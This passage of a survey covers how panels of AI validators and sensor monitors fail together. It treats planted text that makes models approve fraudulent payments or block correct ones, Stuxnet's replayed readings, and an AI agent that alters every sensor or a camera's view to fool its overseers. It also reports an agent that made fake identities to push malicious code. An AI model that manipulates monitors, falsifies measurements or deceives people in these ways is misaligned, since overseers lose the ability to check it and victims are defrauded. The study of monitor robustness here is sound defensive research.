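- *u* is the largest number of honest validators expected to give no usable approval to a valid proposal, because they wrongly reject it, abstain or reply too late.

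The values of *e* and *u* are limits that the panel should rarely exceed, for example no more than 5% of the time. The quorum *q* then has to satisfy three conditions:

- *q* > *f* + *e*. A false proposal can collect at most *f* signatures from corrupted validators and *e* from mistaken ones, so it can't pass.
- 2*q* − *N* > *f*. Any two groups of *q* validators have at least 2*q* − *N* members in common. If this is more than *f*, at least one of them is honest and would not have signed two conflicting proposals, so both can't pass.
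- *q* ≤ *N* − *f* − *u*. A valid proposal can still pass if the corrupted validators refuse to sign and *u* others give no usable approval.

When honest validators make no errors, *e* and *u* are both zero and the earlier limits follow. Blocking false proposals while letting valid ones pass requires *N* > 2*f*, so the smallest possible *N* is 2*f* + 1, the same minimum as for a single monitor. Preventing conflicting approvals as well requires *N* > 3*f*, which raises the minimum to 3*f* + 1.

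He and Yu illustrate the conditions with two imaginary panels of seven validators, each with at most one corrupted member.

| Panel | *e* | *u* | To block false proposals | To prevent conflicts | To let valid proposals pass | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven copies of one model | 5 | 2 | *q* at least 7 | *q* at least 5 | *q* at most 4 | No quorum works |
| Models from three families | 2 | 1 | *q* at least 4 | *q* at least 5 | *q* at most 5 | *q* = 5 |

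Both panels meet the traditional requirement for tolerating one corrupted member, since each has seven members and only 3*f* + 1 = 4 are needed. Only the second can operate safely, and only with a quorum of exactly five. Even then, *e* and *u* may each be exceeded up to 5% of the time, so the probability that both limits hold could be as low as 90%.

He and Yu invented these values and haven't measured *e* or *u* for a real panel. Measuring them requires many proposals whose correct verdicts are known from another source, such as an automated test. A few hundred examples can't show that false approvals are as rare as one in a million. The measurements also go out of date when a model, its instructions or its tools change. An adversary who knows which kinds of proposals the panel tends to misjudge can choose unusual ones that produce more errors than the measurements suggest.

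The average correlation between judges isn't enough to determine *e*. Two panels can have the same individual error rates and the same correlations between pairs of validators, but differ greatly in how often five or six validators are wrong together. Raising the quorum may not help. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 pairs, and 29 of those answers were wrong, so a rule that required all nine to agree would still have accepted those 29.

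He and Yu also prove a general version of the 5% calculation. If one cause can lead enough validators to approve a false proposal, the risk of a false approval is at least the probability of that cause, and adding more copies of the same model won't reduce that risk. A rule that only counts signatures also can't guarantee that an approved proposal is valid without something else, such as a reliable test, independent evidence or a measured limit on shared errors.

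Using different models doesn't remove shared causes of error in the evidence. If all the validators read the same falsified log, or values from the same corrupted sensor, they can all be wrong, however different they are. So a payment check may work better if it counts independent sources of evidence instead of votes.

### One actor posing as many observers

All of these limits compare the number of corrupted observers with the total, so they assume that the monitor can tell observers apart. In a Sybil attack, one actor poses as many observers. Suppose a monitor accepts any answer that four observers give, and anyone can register as an observer. An adversary can register four accounts and send the same false report from each. Signatures don't prevent this, because each account has its own valid key. Requiring more matching reports doesn't help if the adversary can easily register more accounts.

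AI agents can carry out such an attack on their own initiative. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, an agent in a test the institute ran in July 2026 created several fake identities to press the maintainer of a public software project to approve malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

The usual defence is to control who counts as an observer. In Modgil and colleagues' scheme, the parties to a contract name their observers in advance, which keeps strangers out. Open networks such as Bitcoin instead give influence in proportion to computing power, so an actor gains nothing by dividing the same computers among more names. Neither defence makes the observers' judgements independent, because seven companies could each register under their own name and all run the same model.

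## Payment approvals checked by several AI models

Suppose an AI agent that handles a company's bills proposes to pay a supplier, and three strong language models check the payment before it goes out. All three read the invoice e-mail, which an attacker has forged to show a different bank account. The payment matches the invoice, so all three approve it. Three weaker models could do better if one read the invoice, another the company's own record of the supplier, and the third the supplier's online portal. The forged e-mail would then mislead only the first model, and the other two would notice the wrong account.

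Zanolini (2026) tests this comparison in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*. The observers are the checking models. Each checks the payment against one source, an independent record such as the invoice or the supplier file. The monitor is a gateway, a program that collects the models' verdicts and decides whether to pay.

Separate sources don't protect against text planted in the written justification that the agent attaches to each payment, because every model reads that justification. The planted text can make weak models block a correct payment, whichever source they use, while strong models tend to ignore it.

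### Which observers can fail together

The *f* + 1 and 2*f* + 1 limits, and He and Yu's extension of them to honest mistakes, depend only on how many observers fail. But three models reading the same invoice are much easier to fool together than three models reading different records. A fail-prone system captures this difference by listing the sets of observers that can fail together. Computer scientists developed the idea in the 1990s for networks of unreliable machines.

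With such a list, a gateway can replace vote counting with the rule that it pays only if no single set on the list contains all the approvers. Whichever set has failed, at least one approver is outside it and has approved correctly.

In this example, nine observers check a payment, one for each pairing of three model families with three sources. An attacker can corrupt one family with planted text and forge one source at the same time. If the observers are arranged in a grid with a row for each family and a column for each source, each set on the list is one row plus one column. The payment is fraudulent, and the attacker has corrupted family A and forged the invoice.

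| | Invoice | Supplier record | Supplier portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | approves | approves | approves |
| Family B | approves | rejects | rejects |
| Family C | approves | rejects | rejects |

Five of the nine models approve the payment, so under a majority vote the money goes to the attacker. The structural rule blocks the payment because those five models are exactly one of the sets on the list.

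Suppose the payment is correct and the attacker makes the same five models reject it. The four in the lower right still approve. They span two families and two sources, and no single row plus column contains all four, so the payment goes through under the structural rule. A majority vote blocks it. Changing the threshold doesn't help, because any threshold that lets through the correct payment, with four approvals, also lets through the fraud, with five. Zanolini proves that giving the models unequal votes doesn't help either.

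### Two directions of error

A gateway makes a false clear when it pays a fraud and a false alarm when it blocks a correct payment. Zanolini calls a rule safe if it never makes the first error and live if it never makes the second. The grid assumes that the same models can fail in both directions, but a model that blocks a correct payment because of planted text may still refuse a fraud. Zanolini therefore uses two lists of the sets of models that an attacker can fool, one for approving a fraud and one for blocking a correct payment.

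A rule that is both safe and live exists exactly when no set from the first list and set from the second together include every observer. Three observers are enough to show why. One language model reads the invoice, and another reads the portal. A rule engine, an ordinary program that compares account numbers and amounts, checks the supplier record.

- On Monday the payment is correct, but planted text makes both language models reject it. Only the rule engine approves.
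- On Tuesday the payment is a fraud, and the attacker has forged the supplier record. Both language models reject it, and again only the rule engine approves.

The gateway receives the same verdicts on both days, but it should pay on Monday and refuse on Tuesday. No rule can do both, for the same reason that the swarm's monitor couldn't distinguish a lost report from an event that never happened. The two attacks don't have to occur on the same payment.

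Replacing the model on the portal with a second rule engine solves the problem, provided the engine can read the portal's data. Planted text can then remove only one approval from a correct payment, and one forged record can add only one approval to a fraudulent one. A gateway that requires two approvals will therefore approve the correct payment and block the fraudulent one.

Giving every observer a veto protects against mistaken approvals but not mistaken rejections. *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (2026) considers AI validators that review steps in software development. If each validator has a veto, one that approves everything can't override another's rejection of a defect, but one that rejects everything halts all work.

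### Twelve small models

Zanolini tested four small models that anyone can download: Llama 3.1, Ministral 3, Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4. Each model checked payments to fictional suppliers against the invoice, the supplier record and the portal in separate runs, which gave twelve observers. Each observer saw the user's request, the proposed payment, the agent's justification and one of these sources. A payment was correct if the payee, account, amount and reference all matched the true values.

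Without an attack, no observer approved any of 20 fraudulent payments, and none rejected more than 3 of 20 correct payments. The attacks put false details in one source, planted text in a source or in the justification, or combined these methods. Zanolini repeated each attack on many payments and counted an observer as fooled if it gave the wrong verdict on at least half of them.

Zanolini pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and the criteria for success in advance. The pilot produced 30,888 verdicts and failed its main test. Zanolini had put every fooled set on one list, and two of the sets together contained all twelve observers. If the same sets could fail in both directions, no rule would be both safe and live.

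Examining the sets changed the interpretation. Each set that approved frauds consisted of the four readers of a single source (the invoice, the supplier record or the portal). The sets that blocked correct payments had eight to ten members spread over all three sources. The two sets that covered the whole grid were both blocking sets, so neither could have approved a fraud. Zanolini arrived at the two lists only after seeing these results, so pre-registered a second study, the confirmation, with new payments, new attacks and 111,752 verdicts.

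The approvals followed the same pattern in the confirmation. In 99.9% of 3,120 tests with a fraudulent payment, all the observers that wrongly approved it read the same source. The design partly guarantees this, because a forged invoice can reach only the models that read the invoice. The design did not settle whether text in the justification, which all twelve observers read, could persuade models to approve a fraud. None of the texts aimed at particular model families made any family approve half or more of the frauds.

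Planted text was much better at blocking payments. Each of 38 texts aimed at one or two model families made Ministral reject at least half of the correct payments. Of these texts, 17 did the same to Qwen, 9 to Llama and none to Gemma. When Zanolini hid the justification from the models, no text made any family reject more than 6.7% of correct payments.

These results suggest making a payment if its approvers have read at least two different sources. Zanolini compared this rule with several ways of counting votes, using attacks that were not used to set the vote weights and thresholds.

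| The gateway pays if | Frauds paid | Correct payments blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approvers read at least two sources | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| A vote weighted by each observer's past accuracy passes | 0.1% | 7.4% |
| At least 5 of 12 approve | 0.1% | 33.2% |
| At least 7 of 12 approve | 0.0% | 57.1% |
| All 12 approve | 0.0% | 99.3% |

Most of these payments were under attack, so the percentages aren't estimates of how often a company's ordinary payments would fail. Counting votes works badly here because planted text often left only two to four observers approving a correct payment. These were too few for a majority, but they usually read different sources.

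The weighted vote was the best of the counting rules, with a gap of 6.5 percentage points from the two-source rule (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 9.8). The gap shrank to between 3.6 and 5.3 points when Zanolini set the weights without attacks aimed at one of the families and then tested on those attacks.

The two-source rule approves a fraudulent payment if the models that read a forged source are misled by it and one other model approves by chance. This happened in about one fraud test in a thousand. A stricter version requires that, for every source, at least two approvals come from models that did not read it. It eliminated these errors but blocked 13.2% of correct payments.

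### The attack that no rule survives

The confirmation also found that the two lists did not satisfy the condition for a safe and live rule. One text aimed at Gemma led ten of the twelve observers to block correct payments, and the two that still approved both read the invoice. A forged invoice could make the same two approve a fraud, so no rule for these twelve observers is both safe and live against every attack in the study. Six other texts written specifically to break the condition had not broken it. Zanolini reported the broken condition as a negative result, having committed in advance to do so.

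The failure is not entirely clear-cut, because seven of the ten observers blocked only 50% to 65% of the payments, just enough to count as fooled. Some of them still approved many of the payments. Zanolini also simulated an attacker who knows the gateway's rule and picks the most damaging of the 84 attacks. This attacker blocked 10% of correct payments under the two-source rule, 60% under the weighted vote and all of them under a majority vote.

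The pre-registered plan included a second test that added a thirteenth observer, a rule engine that compared the payment with the supplier record. Planted text does not affect the engine. Under the attack that broke the condition, the engine approved along with the two models that read the invoice, so the approvers covered two sources. With the engine, the condition held against every attack in the confirmation. The two-source rule then blocked 0.6% of correct payments, compared with 5.8% for the best vote.

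One rule engine isn't enough if an attacker can persuade every model with planted text and also forge the supplier record, because no observer would then approve a correct payment. To guarantee that correct payments go through when an attacker can persuade every model and forge *b* records, a gateway needs 2*b* + 1 rule engines on independent records, which means three engines for one forged record.

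Zanolini concedes that three engines could also do this job without language models. But an engine needs records with clearly labelled fields, and in this experiment the invoice was an e-mail and the portal was a web page. An engine also can't determine whether a contract clause is acceptable, or detect that a payment matching every record is a duplicate.

### Stronger models

Zanolini then had Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and DeepSeek-V3.2 check a sample of the pilot's payments. These runs were not pre-registered. When a source contained false payment details, the models that read it approved the fraudulent payments, however capable they were. The models differed much more in how they responded to planted text.

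| Model | Correct payments blocked when the justification contained planted text |
|---|---|
| Ministral 3 | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 45.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 28.7% |
| Llama 3.1 | 15.3% |
| Gemma 4 | 8.0% |
| Opus 5.5, Astra and Argon | 0% |

Size doesn't explain this ranking. Gemma was the smallest model in the study, while DeepSeek is far larger than the four small models. The texts had also been written for those four, so Zanolini tried text written for Opus, which changed none of 640 verdicts. That is encouraging, but the search for effective text cost only about $41, and a fraudster could spend far more.

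Opus blocked 30% of correct payments when the invoice e-mail contained a line that looked like a trace of tampering, and none when the extra line was neutral. Astra, Argon and DeepSeek blocked none in either case. The study counts these blocks as errors because the payments were correct, although a careful employee might also stop such a payment and ask questions. The two-source rule tolerates such errors because they affect only the observer that reads the suspicious e-mail.

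When Opus and Astra were the observers, neither majority voting nor the two-source rule made an error. When DeepSeek alone read all three sources, both rules blocked 34.5% of correct payments. The two-source rule therefore does better than voting only when planted text can persuade some of the models but not others.

### Shared errors without an attacker

A company that buys models from different developers may not get independent checks. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models and found that their errors overlap a great deal. On one set of multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they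 came from different ones.

*SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check product data for online shops, measured an average error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Its 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones by the formula for the effective number of judges. The panel still outperformed every individual judge, unlike the panel in Kohli's study. Kohli also tried more sophisticated ways of weighting votes, but these closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy expected from independent judges, even with access to the correct answers.

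Reducing the correlation may also help less than it seems. If two models accept a false claim with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the probability that both accept it is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Halving each model's error rate at the original correlation reduces it to 4.2%.

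*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) found a similarly small benefit from pairing models from different families among 15 open models. It used simple classifiers to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, this pairing lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared false approvals fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another, the correlation also fell, but shared false approvals rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

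Gorbett and colleagues also propose a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask two models about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both accept only the false claim, the test misses the error because their answers are consistent.

Errors on ordinary questions may be a poor guide to which models an attacker can fool together. In Zanolini's confirmation, joint failures under attack had a rank correlation of 0.70 with reading the same source, 0.01 with belonging to the same family, and −0.11 with joint errors on unattacked payments. The comparison favours sources because a forged record reaches only the models that read it. The models also made few errors without an attack. Still, a company that chose its models by their error correlations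 on ordinary payments would have learned little about the risk of joint failure under attack.

### Finding independent sources

Accountants checked payments against separate records long before AI agents existed. Companies keep a master file of approved suppliers, confirm changes of bank details independently, and match each invoice against the purchase order and the record of goods received. They also divide transactions among several people, a practice called segregation of duties, so that nobody can, for example, both add a supplier and approve a payment to it. Zanolini does not claim to have invented the use of separate records, but found only one published AI design that gives different checkers different evidence.

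That design, from *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026), checks each part of a payment according to the evidence available for it. Several sources must support the payee, and the amount must fall within what the purchase order authorised. The account number often has only one source, so the account must match the payee's name at the bank and be on a list of approved accounts. If any check fails, the system abstains and refers the payment to a person.

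Pandey and colleagues tested five models on 80 simulated payments each. Each payment had five documents, and one of them contained planted text in 54 of the 80 payments. Agents that read all the documents together made the fraudulent payment in 72% to 100% of the attacks with four of the models, while Claude Opus 4.8 resisted. The new system made no fraudulent payments with any model and held up at most 4% of the payments that were not under attack.

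Such a system needs information about which sources are independent. Pandey and colleagues calculate the minimum number of parties an attacker would have to corrupt to affect every record of a fact. If a country copies an entry from the United Nations sanctions list into its own, the two lists count as one source for that entry, because corrupting the UN list affects both.

He and Yu (2026), in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, apply a similar count to the reviewers of an action. Suppose three of five reviewers must approve, and three of the five rely on the same out-of-date data feed. That one fault can produce enough approvals, and adding reviewers won't help if the threshold stays at three. In their analysis, copies of one model that read separate evidence can withstand faulty evidence better than three different models that read the same evidence.

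Independent sources are scarce. Pandey and colleagues examined 70,966 people, companies and other entities under sanctions, and found that about three quarters appeared on the lists of only one authority. They also looked for records confirming where 450 software packages came from. About 16% seemed to have three: the package registry, a signed record of how the package was built, and the code repository. But the build record and the repository both depended on GitHub, so an attacker who broke into GitHub could forge both, and no package had three independent records. With two independent records, a gateway can detect a disagreement and abstain, but can't determine which is right.

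Shared material can also be hard to notice. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes two separate checks on a satellite catalogue that both imported the same table of status codes. Any error in the table affected both checks identically, so they could never disagree about a code. No one found the errors until someone consulted the catalogue's own definitions.

Zanolini's experiment avoided this difficulty because its three sources were independent by design. But it covered only one kind of task, in which every field had a correct value. The two-source rule has no such guarantee where honest observers can reasonably disagree, such as on whether an e-mail is appropriate. Before the attacks, Zanolini had rewritten the models' instructions to reduce their errors on ordinary payments, which probably helped them resist text urging them to approve frauds. Zanolini cites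 work by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in which planted text led models overseeing coding agents to let harmful actions pass. If text in the justification could do the same for payments, it could mislead the readers of several sources at once, and the two-source rule would let the fraudulent payment through.

The study also assumes that the original request is legitimate. If someone takes over an employee's account and orders a payment that matches every record, all the observers can correctly report that the details agree. Preventing that kind of fraud requires a check on the request itself, such as approval by a second person.

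## Spoofed sensors, from Stuxnet to AI systems that alter their own measurements

Separate sources helped in Zanolini's payment tests because a forged record misled only the models that read it. An attacker who controls the device that relays every reading can falsify all of them at once, leaving no accurate reading to contradict the false ones. Stuxnet, malicious software that came to light in 2010, used this method against Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Its makers designed an early version to replay normal readings to the control room while it raised the gas pressure in the plant's centrifuges.

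### What the control room displayed

The centrifuges at Natanz spun uranium gas at high speed in groups of 164, called cascades. Small industrial computers, called controllers, read the pressure sensors and operated the valves. The control-room screens and alarms got their data from the controllers, so the operators depended on the controllers to relay the sensor readings.

Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, and McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, in *Stuxnet 0.5*, reconstructed Stuxnet's pressure attack from the code of an early version that was in circulation by November 2007.

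1. The malicious code placed itself between the controller's normal program and the wires to the sensors and valves. At first it passed every signal through unchanged.
2. It waited for the plant to settle into steady operation, which could take about 30 days.
3. It recorded the sensor readings once a second for 21 seconds.
4. It played the recording in a loop to the normal program, and through it to the screens and alarms. Meanwhile, it closed valves that let gas out of the centrifuges.
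5. The normal program kept running on the false readings, but its commands no longer had any effect on the valves.

The code then waited up to about two hours for the pressure to rise. McDonald and colleagues calculate that the target was five times the normal level.

Each stage of a cascade also had its own pressure controller, which should have opened a relief valve. Langner thinks, with some uncertainty, that the malicious code changed the controllers' calibration so that they interpreted any signal as normal pressure. If so, the sensors sent correct signals, and the error arose when the controllers converted those signals into pressure readings.

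Every reading in the 21-second recording was accurate when the code recorded it, but the screens later presented those readings as current. The swarm's monitor would have made a similar error if it had presented its last complete account as current. If each sensor had numbered and signed its own readings, a monitor outside the controller could have detected the repeated numbers. Even a simple search for repeats might have exposed the loop, since the small fluctuations in a real pressure reading don't recur exactly every 21 seconds.

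A later version, from 2009, attacked the speed of the centrifuges instead. It raised the speed from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute for 15 minutes. About a month later, it spent 50 minutes slowing the centrifuges almost to a stop and bringing them back up. Langner found that this version simply suspended the controller's normal program, although many accounts state that it replayed recordings as the earlier version had. The suspended program would otherwise have updated the speeds in the controller's memory, so any screen that read this memory would have kept displaying the last speeds from before the attack. Because the speed is normally constant, a frozen value looks the same as a live one, and a search for repeats would not have revealed the attack.

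### What the operators could conclude

During the pressure attack, the operators saw steady readings and no alarms, which showed only that the controller was sending normal values. They could not tell whether the pressure was normal, because the controller would have sent the same values either way.

Broken centrifuges were evidence that didn't come from the recording, but they were hard to interpret. The plant's centrifuges were an old, unreliable design, and its protection system isolated broken ones so that the rest could keep running. A 2008 press photograph shows a control-room screen with two centrifuges isolated. Langner argues that the attackers wanted to wear the rotors out early, not necessarily to break them during an attack. If so, the failures would not have coincided with anything unusual.

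The Institute for Science and International Security (2010), a research group that studies nuclear programmes, noted that these centrifuges often broke, but that more broke in this period than expected. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* reports that normal failure rates could reach 10% a year, according to officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency. At that rate, a cascade loses a centrifuge about every three weeks, so the operators would have learned almost nothing from one more failure.

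A large cluster of failures is stronger evidence. Between November 2009 and late January 2010, a major problem affected at least 11 cascades in one part of the plant. At a failure rate of 10% a year, 11 cascades would lose about 45 of their 1,804 centrifuges in three months, so a loss near 1,000 would have been conspicuous. The operators could have concluded that something was wrong, but they couldn't have identified the cause. Faulty rotors, poor assembly and sabotage could all have produced the same wreckage, and nothing on their screens pointed to the controllers. Outsiders can't be certain of the cause either. Langner points out that nobody has published how many controllers Stuxnet infected, and that the problems visible in inspectors' reports could have had another cause. McDonald and colleagues also say it is unclear whether the pressure attack succeeded.

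The operators had some evidence that didn't pass through the infected controllers' normal reports. Langner suggests that staff in the centrifuge hall could have heard 164 machines slow down and speed up again if they had taken off their ear protection. Engineers could also have found the suspended program with their diagnostic software, if they'd had a reason to look.

### Working out the truth from corrupted sensors

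At Natanz, a single device could falsify every reading. If an attacker controls only some of the sensors, a monitor may still be able to work out the true state of the plant. Control engineers call this secure state estimation. Shoukry, Nuzzo and colleagues (2014), in *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks*, use a standard model, which without measurement noise is

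*y* = *Cx* + *a*.

Here *x* is the state the monitor is trying to estimate, such as a list of pressures and temperatures, and *y* is the list of readings it receives. The matrix *C* describes what each sensor would read in a given state if nobody interfered. The list *a* contains the amount the attacker adds to each reading, which is zero for an uncorrupted sensor and can be any number for a corrupted one. The monitor has *y* and *C*, and assumes that at most *s* entries of *a* are nonzero, but doesn't know which ones.

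When up to *s* sensors may be corrupted, the monitor can always recover the state if and only if the sensors left after removing any 2*s* of them would still determine it. To see why the number is 2*s*, suppose two states, *x* and *x*′, could each explain the readings with at most *s* corrupted sensors. The two explanations together involve at most 2*s* corrupted sensors, so the readings from the rest fit both states. If those remaining sensors are enough to determine the state, *x* and *x*′ must be the same.

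If the sensors left after removing some 2*s* of them are not enough to determine the state, then two different states, *x* and *x*′, produce the same readings on all but those 2*s* sensors. When the true state is *x*, the attacker can corrupt *s* of the 2*s* sensors so that they read as they would in *x*′. The monitor then receives the same readings as it would if the true state were *x*′ and the other *s* were corrupted.

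If *s* sensors are corrupted, removing 2*s* sensors must leave at least one, so fewer than half of the sensors can be corrupted. Pressure gauges on a single tank, which should all read the same pressure, illustrate this limit.

| Gauges | Most that may be corrupted | Readings | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | One | 10, 50 | Pressure 10 with *a* = (0, 40), or pressure 50 with *a* = (−40, 0) |
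| Three | One | 10, 50, 50 | Pressure 50 with *a* = (−40, 0, 0) |
| Three | Two | 10, 10, 50 | Pressure 10 with *a* = (0, 0, 40), or pressure 50 with *a* = (−40, −40, 0) |

With two gauges, the monitor can detect a disagreement but can't tell which gauge is right, so it should answer "unknown". A third gauge resolves this if at most one of the three can be corrupted, but not if two can be. If two gauges read 10 and one reads 50, a monitor that wrongly assumes only one can be corrupted will conclude that the pressure is 10, and will issue a false clear if it is really 50.

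This is again the limit of 2*f* + 1 observers for a single monitor, but a majority of honest sensors isn't always enough, because sensors can measure different things. Suppose a tank has four pressure gauges and one thermometer, and you can't infer the temperature from the pressure. An attacker who corrupts only the thermometer can report any temperature without conflicting with the four honest gauges.

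Knowing how a system changes over time can help recover its true state when a sensor is corrupted. If a vehicle moves at constant speed and an accurate sensor measures its position as 2 and, one second later, as 3, its speed must be 1. Three position sensors are therefore enough to determine both position and speed even if one is corrupted, since any one of them would be enough alone if it were accurate. Three speed sensors are not enough, because the vehicle's speed doesn't show where it started.

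### Noise, and a claim to beat the limit

Real sensors are never exact, so even uncorrupted ones disagree slightly and the monitor can't just look for matching values. In *Secure State Estimation*, Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues (2015) solve this by checking groups of sensors over a period of time. If one of three sensors may be corrupted, their method takes each of the three pairs, estimates the state from the pair's readings, and checks whether both sensors' readings stay as close to the estimate as ordinary noise would allow.

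The group that passes may include a corrupted sensor, but it always includes at least one uncorrupted sensor. The estimate has to fit that sensor's readings over the whole period, which limits how far the corrupted one can skew it. With enough readings, the average error is close to what the monitor could achieve from uncorrupted sensors alone. Testing every group takes a lot of computation, since with 20 sensors, five of them corrupted, there are 15,504 groups to try. Shoukry and colleagues use a logic solver that avoids checking every combination, and in their simulations it was about ten times as fast as other methods.

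For identical sensors, *Secure State Estimation with Byzantine Sensors* (Ren, Mo and colleagues, 2019) proves that a much simpler rule is the best possible, measured by how quickly the risk of a large error falls as readings accumulate. The monitor averages each sensor's readings over time, discards the highest and lowest averages, and takes the mean of the rest. If five gauges, one of them corrupted, average 49, 50, 50, 51 and 90, the monitor discards 49 and 90 and estimates about 50.3. The paper assumes that the same sensors stay corrupted throughout. If the attacker can switch between sensors, the error could be arbitrarily large.

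Liu (2025), in *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks*, claims to recover a system's state even when more than half of its sensors are corrupted. In one simulation, an attacker had corrupted four of six sensors. Four readings from any one sensor were enough to calculate a candidate state, so the method produced six candidates. The two uncorrupted sensors gave the same state and the four corrupted ones gave four different states, so the method returned the one that appeared twice.

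Liu's method doesn't refute the usual limit, because it works only if the corrupted sensors disagree with one another. If two of the four had pointed to the same false state, the monitor would have had two matching pairs and no way to choose between them. If all four had, the false state would have had more support than the true one. Liu acknowledges that a well-informed attacker could cause this failure, but considers it very hard because the attacker would need exact knowledge of the system. Ren and colleagues instead assume that the attacker fully knows both the system and its true state, on the principle that security should not depend on secrecy. Liu's method may be useful against faults and clumsy attacks, but it offers no guarantee against colluding observers.

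### How a random signal exposes a replay

Comparing sensors with each other doesn't expose a replay of recorded readings from the whole plant, because readings recorded at the same time agree. But the replayed readings don't respond to the controller's current commands. A monitor can test for this by adding small random changes to the commands, which engineers call a watermark, and checking whether the readings follow.

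Suppose a controller slightly raises or lowers a heater's power every minute according to a secret coin toss, and each change moves the temperature 0.2 degrees above or below its usual level a minute later. Readings recorded yesterday reflect yesterday's tosses, so they won't match today's.

| Coin toss | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in power today | up | down | down | up | down | up |
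| Live temperature a minute later | +0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | +0.2 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Replayed temperature from yesterday | +0.2 | +0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The live readings match all six changes, and the replayed ones match three. Without noise, a recording has about one chance in a million of matching 20 tosses in a row. With noise, the monitor needs more readings to tell a live signal from a recording.

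The cost is that the random changes disturb the process. In a simple system whose deviations from the target shrink by a factor *α* at each step, a signal that adds random movements with variance *Q* increases the variance of the output by

*Q* / (1 − *α*²).

If deviations halve at each step, the extra variance is about 1.33*Q*. Doubling *Q* roughly halves the number of noisy readings needed to detect a replay, but it doubles the extra variance. An operator has to decide how much product quality or energy to give up for faster detection. Engineers have looked for ways to improve this tradeoff. *Delay-Induced Watermarking* (2024), for example, builds its signal from the controller's own earlier estimates of the system, delayed by a random amount, and tests the method on a simulated temperature process.

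A watermark might have exposed the pressure attack at Natanz, since the looped 21-second recording could not have responded to new commands. But the check would have had to run outside the infected controller. The malicious code could also read the controller's commands, so a more elaborate version might have calculated the right response and added it to the recording.

### When one agent can reach every sensor

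An AI agent that runs a building, a laboratory or a computer network may have access to all the instruments that a monitor would use to check its work. The agent can then choose every entry of *a*. If the true state is *x* and it wants the monitor to believe in some other state *x*′, it can set

*a* = *C*(*x*′ − *x*).

The readings become

*y* = *Cx* + *C*(*x*′ − *x*) = *Cx*′,

which are exactly the readings that honest sensors would give in state *x*′. If the tank's pressure is 50, for example, the agent can subtract 40 from every gauge, and they will all read 10. No method of comparing the gauges can detect this, because they agree perfectly.

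The rule that fewer than half of the sensors may be corrupted is still true, but its condition isn't met here because the agent can alter every sensor. Adding 300 more gauges doesn't help if the agent can alter those too. A watermark may not help either, because an agent that issues the commands already knows what the response should be, and one that shifts live readings by a fixed amount leaves the response to the watermark in place.

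Sensors that the agent can't reach help. If the monitor can identify them, it can ignore all the others, as the program that checked the file transfers did. If it can't, the sensors out of reach must outnumber those the agent can corrupt, and their readings must be enough to determine the state.

"Reach" also includes a sensor's physical surroundings. Shoukry and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers interfered with the speed sensors of a car's anti-lock brakes without opening the system, in a way that could make the driver lose control. Even a camera with perfectly secure wiring will film a convincing fake placed in front of it.

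### The vault and the camera

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) considered what to do if an AI system can fool any sensor that people install. In their thought experiment, an AI operates a high-security vault that protects a diamond, and people watch the diamond through a camera. The AI has a predictor that predicts what the camera will show if the AI takes a given sequence of actions. People judge whether the predicted video looks good, and the AI searches for actions that lead to good-looking videos.

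Some sequences of actions are too complicated for people to follow. One might stop a thief, while another might let the thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted videos look the same, so people would rate them equally. Unlike Stuxnet, this example needs no outside attacker, because the search selects actions whose predicted video looks good, and tampering with the camera's view can produce such a video.

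Christiano and colleagues support installing several independent sensors but don't think it is enough. Extra cameras might fail against a sufficiently capable system, depending on the details of each case. They also consider it dangerous to have a powerful AI constantly searching for plans that would fool its overseers.

Their alternative relies on the predictor's internal representation of the tampering, without which it couldn't accurately predict that a stolen diamond will still appear on screen. They propose training an additional part of the model, called a reporter, to use the predictor's internal information to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People can train the reporter on simple cases where they are sure of the answer, and hope that its answers stay truthful in the cases they can't judge.

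At least two kinds of reporter would do equally well in training. A direct translator puts into words what the predictor has represented about the diamond. A human simulator reports what a person would conclude from the video.

| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe and people can see that it is | Safe | Safe |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | Stolen | Stolen |
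| A thief takes the diamond and a trick hides the theft | Stolen | Safe |

The training cases come only from the first two rows, because people can't label the third correctly. Training therefore gives no reason to prefer the translator. If people mislabel some cases, training favours the simulator, which reproduces their mistakes.

Translation may also be difficult in itself. The predictor might record what is at each point in space, while a person thinks in terms like "inside the vault" or "in the thief's bag". That is easy to translate, but a more advanced model might represent the world in ways that are much harder to match with human concepts.

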